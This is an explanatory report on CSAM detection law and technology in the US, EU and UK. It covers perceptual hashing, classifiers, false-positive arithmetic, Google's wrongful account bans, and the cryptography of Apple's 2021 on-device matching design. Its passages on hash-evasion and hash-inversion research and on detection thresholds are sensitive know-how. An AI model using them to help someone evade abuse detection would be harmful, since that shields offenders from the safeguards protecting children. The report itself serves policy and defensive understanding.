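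*No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, negotiators on the draft law had reached compromises on almost everything except detection. They met again on 29 September but did not agree on private chats. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish campaign blog, summarizes the official report on that meeting. Ireland, which was chairing the Council, said it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model of targeted searches in private messages. It thought some governments might accept other safeguards, such as reviews after a search, if these did not block or delay voluntary scanning.

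EU governments disagree about what providers should be allowed to search for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community, describes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November on their positions. At least nine countries wanted voluntary searches to cover known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. Several others wanted searches limited to known and new CSAM, and some to known CSAM alone. Italy separately called for end-to-end encrypted content to be explicitly excluded, in a statement published by the Council of the EU (2026) in July.

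Parliament wants searches limited to known material and particular users, and approved by a judge. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) that any text allowing mass surveillance would not survive in court. By contrast, the Commission's representative said in the German cable that legal uncertainty was keeping some providers from searching at scale across the EU.

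By June, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. But on 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that a new Irish proposal would remove the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning.

The member states' ambassadors met that day, with Ireland's negotiating mandate on the agenda. The next talks with Parliament were set for 8 December, and Reuter thought they were far from certain to produce a deal. If the talks fail, Regulation 2026/1881 stays in force until April 2028.

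Most of this dispute concerns private messages, but storage companies should follow it too, because the Commission's proposal also covers services that store users' content. It would require these services to assess the risk that people will use them for abuse. CADE's *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules* explains that under the Council's version, national authorities could require companies to remove or block CSAM.

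### How the EU's nudification ban affects ordinary image editors

The AI Act's ban on nudification tools, which has applied since 2 December, may matter sooner for AI image editors than the CSA Regulation does. The Act requires safeguards before release, so the developer of a general image editor can't rely on having designed it for holiday photos if users can easily use it to undress people in images without their consent.

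As with Grok, scanning uploads for CSAM isn't enough to prevent this, so the provider has to check requests or results, or train the model not to make such images. None of these measures requires the provider to search a user's other files or keep the photo afterwards.

Running the model on the user's device probably doesn't remove the duty either, because the AI Act regulates systems that companies put on the market, wherever the processing takes place. A company that offers a downloadable model would need safeguards that work without the photo being sent to the company.

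A photo doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to a sexual or intimate edit. The simplest policy is to refuse all such edits of real people, but this would also block some legitimate work, such as a professional photographer retouching nudes of a consenting model. To allow that work, a provider would need some evidence of consent, which means collecting more information about the people in the pictures.

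### United Kingdom: searching what users share publicly

The UK has gone further than the US or the EU in requiring platforms to look for CSAM. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, finalized measures that would require large platforms to use tools that detect both known and new CSAM (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). The requirement covers only content that users share publicly. If Parliament approves the measures, they will take effect in February 2027.

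Platforms that host user-shared content will also have to permanently ban adults they discover sharing CSAM or grooming children. Ofcom has made exceptions for victims, and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images they receive. These exceptions matter because someone could send CSAM to another person to harass them or get them banned.

The Online Safety Act's main duties for platforms apply where one user can encounter another's content. A photo editor that returns each picture only to the person who uploaded it generally falls outside them. If the company adds a public gallery, it may have to screen what users post there, but the November measures wouldn't require it to search users' private drafts.

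Ofcom said it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", so the new measures don't require scanning on phones or computers. For encrypted chats, its guidance lets platforms judge a group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms identified in a police report. Ofcom acknowledged that acting against a whole group in this way could seriously interfere with users' privacy.

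Under a separate power in section 121 of the Act, Ofcom can order a company to use accredited technology to find CSAM, including in private communications. The government's accuracy standards for such technology took effect only in September 2026, and Martin reported in November that Ofcom had not announced accrediting any tool. The November rules make an exception where a measure would "materially compromise the security" of a service, but Ofcom warned that high costs or the need to redesign a product would not justify an exception on their own.

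### Duties by country and type of service

This table shows the legal position in early December 2026. In all three jurisdictions, a service that combines several functions may have different duties for each function.

| Type of service | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editor with no sharing | No duty to search; must report CSAM it knows of | May search if the GDPR allows it; AI editors need safeguards against CSAM and non-consensual sexual content | Generally outside the Online Safety Act's duties for platforms |
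| Private cloud storage | Same as for an editor | May search if the GDPR allows it; must accept reports of illegal content and alert authorities to suspected threats to life or safety | November measures don't require searches of private files |
| Messages without end-to-end encryption | Same as for an editor | May search until 3 April 2028 under Regulation 2026/1881, with a legal basis under the GDPR | No search required unless Ofcom issues a section 121 notice |
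| End-to-end encrypted messages | No duty to search; must report CSAM it knows of, for example from a user's complaint | Regulation 2026/1881 doesn't permit scanning | November measures don't require message scanning; section 121 could apply |
| Publicly shared content | Same as for an editor | No general duty to search; may do so if the GDPR allows it | Large platforms must detect known and new CSAM from February 2027, if Parliament approves |

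## Choosing a detector and planning for its mistakes

Providers that screen uploads can use hash matching to find known CSAM, a classifier to find new material, or both. Almost all uploads are harmless, so even a very accurate detector can flag more innocent pictures than illegal ones. Providers therefore have to plan what happens after a flag as carefully as they choose the detector.

### How hash matching recognizes a known image

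The simplest kind of hash, such as MD5, finds only exact copies. Saving a photo again at slightly lower quality changes the file's data, which changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash describes what the picture looks like, so it changes only a little.

Meta published the code for its perceptual hash, PDQ, in 2019. Based on the descriptions in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) and by Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, matching with PDQ works roughly like this:

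1. The software makes a small copy of the image, 64 pixels on each side, and keeps only its brightness.
2. It uses a calculation called a discrete cosine transform to describe the copy as a mixture of patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to finer detail. It keeps 256 numbers, which record how strong each pattern is.
3. It compares each number with the median of them all. Numbers above the median become 1 and the rest become 0, which gives a hash of 256 bits.
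4. It counts how many bits differ between this hash and each hash on the list of confirmed CSAM. If few enough differ, the image counts as a match.

The provider decides how many bits can differ before two hashes no longer match. According to research cited in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024), many ordinary edits change less than 10% of a hash's bits, while most pairs of different images differ in more than 30%. For PDQ, that is about 25 bits and 77 bits. A cutoff near 77 would catch more altered copies than one near 25, but it would also match more unrelated pictures.

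PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, is the most widely used tool of this kind. It divides a small grayscale copy of the image into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. The resulting hash has 1,152 bits, over four times as many as PDQ's. Microsoft requires users to sign nondisclosure agreements, so outside researchers can't test PhotoDNA as freely as PDQ.

Hash matching misses some altered copies, and people can sometimes evade it deliberately. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested PDQ on product catalog photos that they had altered in many ways, some of them drastic. PDQ matched compressed and resized photos almost perfectly, but at a strict setting it recognized only about half of the altered photos overall. Real CSAM may circulate with milder changes, so the result isn't an estimate of how much of it PDQ would catch.

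Hash matching also can't find new material. *CaseLinker* (2026) points out that a match doesn't show who made an image, who the victim is or how the image spread.

### Whether a hash can reveal the picture

Organizations share hashes partly because a list of codes seems much safer than a collection of abuse images. Research from 2024 suggests that the European Commission goes too far when it says that nobody can use a hash to recreate an image. The Commission makes this claim in *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), its report on voluntary scanning under the EU's earlier exception for messaging services.

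Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, trained a model on 1,000 celebrity photos and their hashes. When they gave it the hash of another celebrity photo, it produced an approximation of the original with identifiable features such as hair color and face shape. This worked to some extent for PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, which Apple developed for its scanning plan.

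Madden and colleagues got more reassuring results. Their reconstructions failed on a varied set of photos. With faces, they had some success, but only for PhotoDNA, and even then the person wasn't recognizable. The two studies used different models and judged success differently, so they don't settle how much a hash reveals about the original photo. In October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues were still treating the risk as real.

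A provider should therefore protect its hashes of users' photos almost as carefully as the photos. The same applies to hashes from NCMEC's Take It Down service, which lets people submit hashes of sexual images taken of them before they turned 18 so that platforms can remove copies. The service received more than 130,000 submissions in 2025.

### How a classifier judges a new image

Developers train a classifier on many images labeled as CSAM or harmless until it separates the two groups well. The classifier then scores each new image, and the provider flags those that score above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but misses more abuse.

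Google introduced a classifier for previously unidentified CSAM in 2018. According to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), Google trained it on potentially illegal images from users' accounts and on harmless images, which were meant to keep it from flagging photos of babies in the bath or children running through sprinklers.

In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Google's Jasper (2022) wrote that about 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known CSAM. The other 10% matters more than its size suggests, because a new image may show a child who is still being abused. These figures cover only what Google found, and nobody knows how much new material its classifier missed.

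A classifier for CSAM must judge whether an image is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. The second judgment is hard even on its own. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested ways to remove pictures of children from AI training data. On one set of captioned images, the best method found 93.9% of the pictures of children, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. That false positive rate may be acceptable for cleaning a dataset, where each mistake removes one training image, but it would be disastrous if the method were the only test before a report to the police.

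Even perfectly accurate judgments of age and nudity would not show why someone took a photo. A picture of a toddler's rash can look much the same whether a parent took it for a doctor or someone took it for sexual purposes.

### Checking the prompt, the input and the output

A storage service only has to check the files it receives. A generative editor also receives instructions and makes new images, so it needs checks on both. Google's *What is CSAM?* lists protections against prompts that seek CSAM, abusive outputs, and CSAM in its models' training data.

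Each check catches different kinds of misuse:

| Misuse | Prompt check | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading known CSAM to alter it | Only if the words give it away | Yes, by hash | Yes, by classifier |
| Uploading new CSAM to alter it | Only if the words give it away | Yes, by classifier | Yes, by classifier |
| Sexualizing an ordinary photo of a child | Often | No, because the photo is harmless | Yes, by classifier |
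| Asking for CSAM in words alone | Often | There is no input | Yes, by classifier |

"Yes" means that the check can catch the misuse, not that it always will. The prompt check is the weakest for an editor, because people can alter a picture with a brush or a menu without typing anything. Most of the offender reports that NCMEC classified in its 2025 AI figures involved no text prompt. Prompts can also be ambiguous, so the software has to consider the words and the image together. "Remove the jacket" is harmless for a catalog photo of a coat stand but may not be for a photo of a person.

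These checks can lead to different responses. If an output check stops a harmless edit, the user loses a few seconds and can try again, so the provider can make the check strict as long as a block doesn't automatically count as evidence against the user. The model may have added nudity that nobody asked for, and a user shouldn't be reported for the model's mistake. The US duty to report still applies if a reviewer finds apparent CSAM in an input or an output.

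### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a service receives 10 million uploads, 10 of which are illegal, and its detector catches 90% of the illegal ones. The number of false flags depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, the share of harmless uploads the detector flags.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
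| Illegal images flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Illegal images missed | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless images flagged | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged image is illegal | About 0.1% | About 47% |

A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless uploads. With almost 10 million harmless uploads, that is about 10,000 false flags, or about 1,100 for each illegal image it finds. Reviewers who spent 30 seconds on each flag would need 83 hours, and they would see thousands of pictures that their owners had every right to keep private.

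The result depends just as much on how common illegal images are. If 10,000 of the 10 million uploads were illegal instead of 10, the detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would find 9,000 of them, and almost half its flags would be correct. A tool widely used for abuse might have a rate of illegal images that high, but most services probably don't. Microsoft told the European Commission that in 2024 it found about 26,000 CSAM items among 9.6 billion, or 2.7 per million. LinkedIn found one image among more than 24 million images and videos from the EU.

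### Which error rates are realistic

The European Commission cites an estimated false positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion for PhotoDNA. The figure comes from 2019 testimony to Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the tool. The Commission doesn't say whether it applies to each upload or to each comparison between an upload and a hash on the list. If it applies to each comparison, the rate per upload could be far higher, because each upload is compared with many hashes.

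A detector compares every upload with the whole list, so a longer list creates more chances for a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate the expected number of false matches per upload by multiplying the error rate for one comparison by the length of the list. With NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes, 10 million uploads would produce about 2,400 false matches if PhotoDNA made one error in 50 billion comparisons, but almost certainly none if it made one error in 50 billion uploads.

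Results from real services suggest that hash matching is accurate but not that close to perfect. In 2024, Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged on the EU services covered by the Commission's report. EFF, a US digital rights group, cites a worse result from LinkedIn, which uses PhotoDNA. In the second half of 2021, reviewers confirmed CSAM in only 31 of 75 cases. If LinkedIn handled images at about the same rate then as in 2023, the other 44 cases would be roughly four per million images. One in a million is therefore a reasonable starting point for planning, but a provider should measure its own rate.

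Some of these errors may come from the list rather than the matching. If someone lists a legal image by mistake, the software will match every copy of it. Google says it reviews each hash it receives from other organizations before using it, which may help explain its lower error rate.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is plausible for classifiers, but the published evidence is thin. The Commission cites a 2021 statement by Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection tools, that its classifier can be set to "a 99% precision rate", and says this means a false positive rate of 0.1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it depends on how much CSAM the tested images contain. If the classifier catches 90% of CSAM, the two figures are consistent only if about one image in ten is CSAM. In the example with 10 illegal uploads in 10 million, the same classifier would need a false positive rate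 of about 1 in 110 million to reach 99% precision.

More recent figures are hard to compare. Yubo, a social app, reported that moderators took no action on 13% of its automatic flags in 2024, but that figure combines new CSAM with grooming. The providers in the Commission's report didn't give separate error rates for each technology. Anyone buying a classifier should ask how often it flags ordinary family photos and test it on uploads like the ones the service receives.

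### What happens after a flag, and who sees the image

A careful process has several steps between a flag and a closed account:

| Step | What happens | Who sees the image |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software finds a hash match or a high classifier score | Nobody |
| Second check | Different software tests the flagged image | Nobody |
| Human review | A trained reviewer decides whether it is apparent CSAM | The provider's reviewer |
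| Report | The provider sends NCMEC the image and account details | Possibly an NCMEC analyst, then police |
| Account action | The provider warns the user or restricts or closes the account | Possibly reviewers, who may also see other files |
| Notice | The provider tells the user what it has done and how to appeal | Nobody new |
| Appeal | A reviewer reconsiders the decision | Usually another reviewer |

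The second check can greatly reduce the number of private photos that reviewers see. If it cleared 99% of the false flags in the first example, they would look at about 100 harmless images instead of 10,000. But this works only if the two detectors make different mistakes. Two classifiers that both react to an unclothed toddler will flag many of the same bath photos.

Kazempourradi and colleagues found a similar problem with hashes. Adding a second test that compared small details in the two pictures cut PDQ's false matches from 267 to 134, with little loss of detection. Many of the remaining false matches were near-copies of listed pictures, so they passed both tests. Making the second test strict enough to remove every false match reduced the share of altered images recognized from 49.5% to 6.5%.

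Human review adds judgment, and the US court cases show that it can affect whether police need a warrant. Google says people review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts on it. For known material, reviewers audit matches but may not look at each one.

NCMEC's analysts don't look at every reported file either. Once they have labeled an image, software recognizes later copies, so staff don't have to see the same abuse again and can concentrate on new images.

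After finding CSAM, Google may examine "surrounding content" and other information in the account to look for more and decide on a penalty. A user who appeals also agrees to let Google review the account's data, so someone trying to correct a mistake about one photo may have to let reviewers see others.

### The fathers whose medical photos cost them their accounts

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and painful. The New York Times, which told his story in August 2022, called him Mark to protect his reputation. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment, so Mark took some with his Android phone and his wife sent them to the doctor. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection cleared up.

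The phone had also backed up the photos to Google's servers, where the classifier flagged them. A Google reviewer would have looked at the photos before the company reported them to NCMEC. Two days after taking them, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal.

He lost his email, his contacts and the photos of his son's early years. Google also provided his phone service, so he lost his number too. Without it or his email address, he couldn't receive the security codes he needed to sign in to other services. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google turned him down a few days later without giving a reason.

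Within a week of Mark taking the photos, the San Francisco police had obtained a search warrant for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and files. Mark learned of the investigation only in December, from a letter. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred" and had tried to reach him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, without success. He considered suing, but decided it wasn't worth the likely $7,000 cost.

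Much the same thing happened to a father in Houston, whom the newspaper called Cassio. A pediatrician had asked him for photos of his toddler's infection, and his phone also backed them up to Google. Google disabled his account while he was buying a house, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he asked to use a new email address. The police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the pediatrician, but he didn't get his account back either.

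Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. They had also found a video in his account of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought it was probably an innocent recording of his wife and son one morning. The reporter who saw the medical photos thought the decision to flag them was understandable, because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals.

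The classifier was only partly to blame. It had found the kind of image it was built to find, and the human review that was supposed to catch such mistakes didn't. The reviewers had the photos but not the messages with the nurse or doctor. Google didn't change its decision even after Mark supplied the explanation and later the police report. An appeal can correct this kind of mistake only if the reviewer takes new evidence seriously.

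### What Google has changed since

In October 2022, Jasper wrote that Google was working on giving more detailed reasons for suspensions and would let people who appealed submit documents from police or "relevant independent professionals", which could include doctors. Reporting from that December, quoted in Michael Tsai's *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), described a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. Google restored her account after four months, once The New York Times had raised the case.

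Google now says it chooses a penalty based on the type and severity of the violation. It may show an educational warning or restrict some services instead of closing the account. Users can appeal only twice. They can add information to the second appeal, which a reviewer evaluates. Google doesn't promise to restore an account if the police clear its owner.

Even so, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, the reporter later confirmed that neither father had recovered his account, although one got back some of the data that Google had given the police.

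404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer, Mark Russo, who uploaded a widely used AI dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. His report to a child safety organization led to the dataset's removal, but he still couldn't use his accounts for months. The detector had correctly flagged the images, but Google misjudged the person who uploaded them. PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from people who said Google had flagged innocent family photos, including one who said Google had rejected an appeal after 10 minutes. These complaints are unverified, so they don't show how common the problem is.

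A provider can limit the damage in such cases by suspending only the service involved and preserving the rest of the account until the appeal and any police inquiry are over. The user then keeps any phone service tied to the account, so investigators can still reach them.

### How often providers admit mistakes

Under the EU's earlier exception for messaging services, companies that scanned messages had to report their errors and the complaints they received. The European Commission published these figures for 2024:

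| Provider | Reported error rate | What the rate measures | User complaints | Reversed after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected | 216 | 19 accounts |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored, as a share of items it acted on | About 76,900 | About 1,800 items |
| Yubo | 13% | Flags for new CSAM or grooming that led to no action | 31 | 0 accounts |

The error rates can't be compared, because each company measured something different. Meta counts a decision as correct unless the user complained and won, so it leaves out people who gave up or never understood they could appeal. Microsoft received no complaints, yet it reversed decisions connected with 34 items.

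The appeal results are also hard to interpret. Google restored 9% of the accounts whose owners complained in 2024, up from 3% in 2023, when it restored 10 of 297. These numbers are small and cover only a few services in the EU, so the rise doesn't necessarily reflect a fairer process. At Meta, the share fell from almost 5% to just over 2%. A low rate could mean that the original decisions were good or that the appeals were poor. The Commission drew no conclusion because the companies hadn't explained what people complained about or why they won.

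### What the number of reports shows about effectiveness

Companies are finding a great deal of suspected abuse, as NCMEC's 21.3 million reports in 2025 show, but that total doesn't measure how many children the reports protect. NCMEC found that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos in company reports that year were unique. Images of one child have appeared in its submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Removing repeated copies still helps the victim, even if it doesn't lead to a new arrest.

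Changes in the total can also mislead, because reports can fall without any fall in abuse. Fight the New Drug, an advocacy group, notes that reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC began to bundle reports of viral content. NCMEC also attributes some of the fall to messaging services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped detecting abuse.

NCMEC tries to identify the reports that investigators can use. A "referral" contains enough information for police to investigate, usually including user details, the imagery and a possible location. An "informational" report has too little information or concerns imagery that people have already reported many times. In 2025, NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Roughly four in five reports were probably usable, but the exact share is unclear because the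 two counts add up to more than the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received.

Police open far fewer cases than the number of reports they receive. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. Swedish authorities told the European Commission that several reports can concern the same user and that some describe nothing illegal under Swedish law.

Reports from AI companies have been particularly uneven. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports related to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of them, about possible CSAM in training data, and none contained information investigators could act on. More than half the reports from Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI also lacked enough information to show where the offense took place. NCMEC says reports from Amazon and X.AI improved significantly in early 2026.

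A new editing service can avoid this problem by testing before launch that each report includes the available account and location details and indicates whether the image is AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, companies labeled about 11,000 reported files as AI-generated, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. When an AI-generated image isn't labeled, investigators could spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist.

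Even figures about victims need careful interpretation. In 2021, NCMEC said it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, and The New York Times reported that the sons of Mark and Cassio were among them.

The best evidence would link reports to rescued children and convictions, but few governments collect it. In 2022, Sweden received 16,800 reports and counted 123 convictions connected with NCMEC reports. These numbers don't give a success rate, because one offender can generate many reports and trials take time. Most other EU countries couldn't say which convictions began with a company's report.

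Patrick Breyer, a prominent opponent of scanning, argues in his *Chat control evaluation report* that the Commission has again failed to show that mass scanning works. He is right that the figures don't establish whether its benefits justify its effect on privacy, and the Commission itself says the data are insufficient for a definitive answer. But missing records don't show that scanning is useless. The Commission concludes that voluntary reporting has helped identify a significant number of victims, and NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

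## How Apple's 2021 design matched photos on the device

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known CSAM among the photos people backed up to iCloud, without looking at their other photos. Apple never deployed it, but published the protocol, its error estimates and reviews by outside experts, so it is the most fully documented attempt to screen uploads without reading them.

The design divided the work between the phone and Apple's servers. During upload, the phone would compare each photo with a list of known CSAM and encrypt the result. Apple could read the results for an account only if about 30 photos matched. Because the system relied on a list, it would have missed new abuse material, but it would have been much less likely than a classifier to flag a parent's medical photos of their child.

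The design limited what Apple would learn from screening, but Apple could still access the photos in iCloud. Educated Guesswork's *Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* pointed out that these photos weren't end-to-end encrypted at the time, so Apple could have scanned them on its servers. It suggested that Apple might be preparing to encrypt them that way. A cloud editor would gain less from such a system because it has to open photos anyway to edit them.

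### Computing a code with NeuralHash

The phone would first compute a perceptual hash of the photo with NeuralHash, which uses a neural network to pick out the picture's features and then reduces them to a 96-bit code. NeuralHash only tests whether two pictures are versions of the same image. It isn't a CSAM classifier, and Apple didn't train it on abuse images.

Apple's encrypted comparison could only test whether two hashes were identical, while PDQ matching allows a few bits to differ. NeuralHash therefore had to give an altered copy the same hash as the original. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) shows a color photo and a black-and-white version with the same hash.

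NeuralHash often fails to do this. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, extracted it from an iPhone, where it remains even though Apple withdrew the scanning plan. They ran it on about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces and identified at least 4,629 that should have shared a hash with another photo. NeuralHash missed about 65% of them. Some of these photos showed the same person in a very similar pose, which is harder to match than a compressed copy. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results.

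### Comparing the code with a list the phone can't read

The phone would then compare the hash with Apple's list using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding which items two parties have in common without revealing the others. In Apple's version, only Apple would see the result. If users could see it, someone could test pictures to find out which ones they could upload undetected.

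Apple would "blind" each hash on the list by scrambling it with a secret number. It would then put the blinded hashes in a table and send the same table to every phone as part of the operating system. The original hash determines which row its blinded version goes in. In Educated Guesswork's simplified example, a hash that ends in 7 goes in row 7. Apple would fill empty rows with random values, so nobody could tell from the table which rows held a real hash.

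*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation, which uses points on an elliptic curve. A computer can add these points together or multiply them by a whole number. Multiplying is easy, but finding the number from the result is infeasible with current technology. G is a public point, α is Apple's secret number, and H(x) is the point that corresponds to hash x.

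1. Apple publishes L = αG. In the row for each listed hash x, it stores P = αH(x).
2. The phone computes the hash of a new photo, y, and looks up P in the row for y. It picks two random numbers, β and γ, and calculates Q = βH(y) + γG and S = βP + γL.
3. The phone uses S to encrypt the result. It sends Apple the encrypted result and Q, but not S.
4. Apple multiplies Q by its secret number, which gives αQ = βαH(y) + γL.

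If the photo's hash is the one in that row, αH(y) equals P, so αQ equals S and Apple can decrypt the result. If the row holds a different hash or a random value, αQ won't work as a key. The phone doesn't have α, so it can't check whether αQ equals S.

The real table gives each hash two possible rows, and the phone does the calculation for both. Apple would leave out the few hashes that didn't fit, so the system would miss a small number of listed images. False matches would come almost entirely from NeuralHash. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021), which Apple published with its plans, considers a false match from the encrypted comparison itself about as likely as guessing an encryption key.

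### Keeping the vouchers closed until enough photos match

The phone would put the encrypted result in a "safety voucher" and upload one with every photo, whether or not the photo matched. Each voucher would have two layers of encryption, and Apple could open the outer one only if the photo matched the list. The inner layer would protect the photo's NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy.

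The phone uses one key for the inner layers of all its vouchers. It puts one share of that key inside the outer layer of each voucher and never sends Apple the whole key. This method, called threshold secret sharing, splits a secret so that a certain number of shares reveal it but any smaller number reveal nothing.

Suppose the secret is the number 7 and the threshold is two shares. The phone draws a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 7, such as y = 3x + 7, and uses points on the line as shares, such as (1, 10) and (4, 19). Someone with only the first point can draw lines through it that cross the axis at any height, so they know nothing about the secret. Only one line passes through both points, so someone with both can work out the secret. The line rises 9 while moving 4 − 1 = 3 to the right, so its slope is 3 and it crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7.

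A threshold of three would need a curve that three points determine, such as a parabola, and a threshold of 30 needs one that 30 points determine. The phone can keep making points on the same curve as the user adds photos. Apple would get a usable share only from a photo that matched the list, because shares from other photos would stay inside the outer layer. With 29 shares, Apple would know no more about the inner key than with none, and Pinkas notes that even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

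### Hiding the running count

With secret sharing alone, Apple could still count an account's matches by seeing how many outer layers opened. It could single out an account with three matches, even though it couldn't see the pictures.

The phone would therefore sometimes replace a real voucher with a synthetic one. A synthetic voucher's outer layer always opens, but the voucher contains a random point instead of a real share. In an example from Decentralized Thoughts, a blog where cryptographers analyzed the protocol, 95 vouchers appear to match, of which 25 are real and 70 are synthetic. Apple can't tell them apart and has too few real shares to recover the key.

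Apple can separate real shares from random ones only after the number of real shares passes the threshold. Any two points lie on some line, so two real shares look no different from two random ones, but several points are unlikely to fall on the same line by chance. Apple's system uses a more complicated version of this test.

The synthetic vouchers would only partly hide the number of real matches. Educated Guesswork notes that the number of vouchers that open sets an upper limit on real matches. If Apple knew how often phones made synthetic vouchers, it could also estimate how many matches were real. In the example, if Apple expected about 70 synthetic vouchers and saw 95 vouchers open, it could guess that about 25 were real. Phones could make this harder by varying the rate from one account to another, but Apple could still estimate the overall share of matching photos across all its users.

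### What Apple's reviewers would have seen

After an account passed the threshold, Apple could recover the inner key and open the vouchers for the matching photos, but not those for the other photos.

Apple's servers would then check the low-resolution copies with a second perceptual hash. If the copies still matched known CSAM, a reviewer would look at them. Apple (2021) said in its security review that reviewers would disable the account and report it to NCMEC only if they confirmed that the pictures were CSAM. Reviewers wouldn't compare the pictures with the listed originals, which Apple didn't have.

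Human review would protect someone whose holiday photos had matched by coincidence, because the reviewer would see that they didn't show abuse. It would offer less protection to someone with medical photos like the ones Google's reviewers misjudged.

### Why Apple set the threshold at 30

Apple ran NeuralHash on 100 million photos that weren't CSAM, compared them with hashes from NCMEC's collection, and found three false matches. In a separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, it found none.

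To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one false match per million photos, about 33 times the rate it had measured. It also assumed a photo library larger than any on iCloud. It then chose a threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

Apple didn't publish the formula, but a Poisson model, which is the standard way to estimate how often rare, independent events occur, gives similar results. If a library contains N photos and each has a probability p of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = Np. The chance of 30 or more is:

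P(30 or more) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to k = 29

For a library of one million photos, λ is 1. The chance of exactly 30 false matches is e^(−1) / 30!, and higher match counts add very little to the total. Since 30! is about 2.7 × 10^32, the chance of 30 or more false matches is about 1.4 × 10^−33.

| Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
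| 100,000 | 0.1 | About 3 × 10^−63 |
| 1 million | 1 | About 1 × 10^−33 |
| 5.8 million | 5.8 | About 1 × 10^−12 |
| 10 million | 10 | About 3 × 10^−7 |

The library would therefore need about 5.8 million photos to reach Apple's limit of one in a trillion. If Apple chose the lowest threshold that met this limit, it must have assumed a library of roughly 5.4 to 5.8 million photos. Some of Apple's documents say an account must exceed the threshold. If that means 31 matches, the library would need about 6.2 million photos to reach the limit.

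Without the threshold, someone with 5.8 million harmless photos could expect about six false flags. The threshold lowers the risk so much that even if a billion people each had a library that size, the expected number of wrongly flagged accounts would be about 0.001.

In exchange, the system would ignore anyone with fewer than 30 matches, even if every match was a confirmed picture of child abuse. Any copies that NeuralHash missed would raise the effective threshold. If it missed a third, for example, a person could store about 45 known images before Apple could see any of them. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, another review that Apple published, Forsyth (2021) judged the rate of missed images to be "moderate" but thought the system was nearly certain to catch anyone who stored many.

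### How good the error estimate was

The larger test produced only three false matches, a count that could be low by chance. The true rate for photos like the ones Apple tested could plausibly be as high as 9 in 100 million, which is still far below the assumed rate of one in a million.

The pornography test is less reassuring because it used only 500,000 pictures. Finding no errors in that many is consistent with a true error rate of up to about six per million. At that rate, someone with a million such pictures would have about a 1 in 400 billion chance of being wrongly flagged, which is tiny but above Apple's limit.

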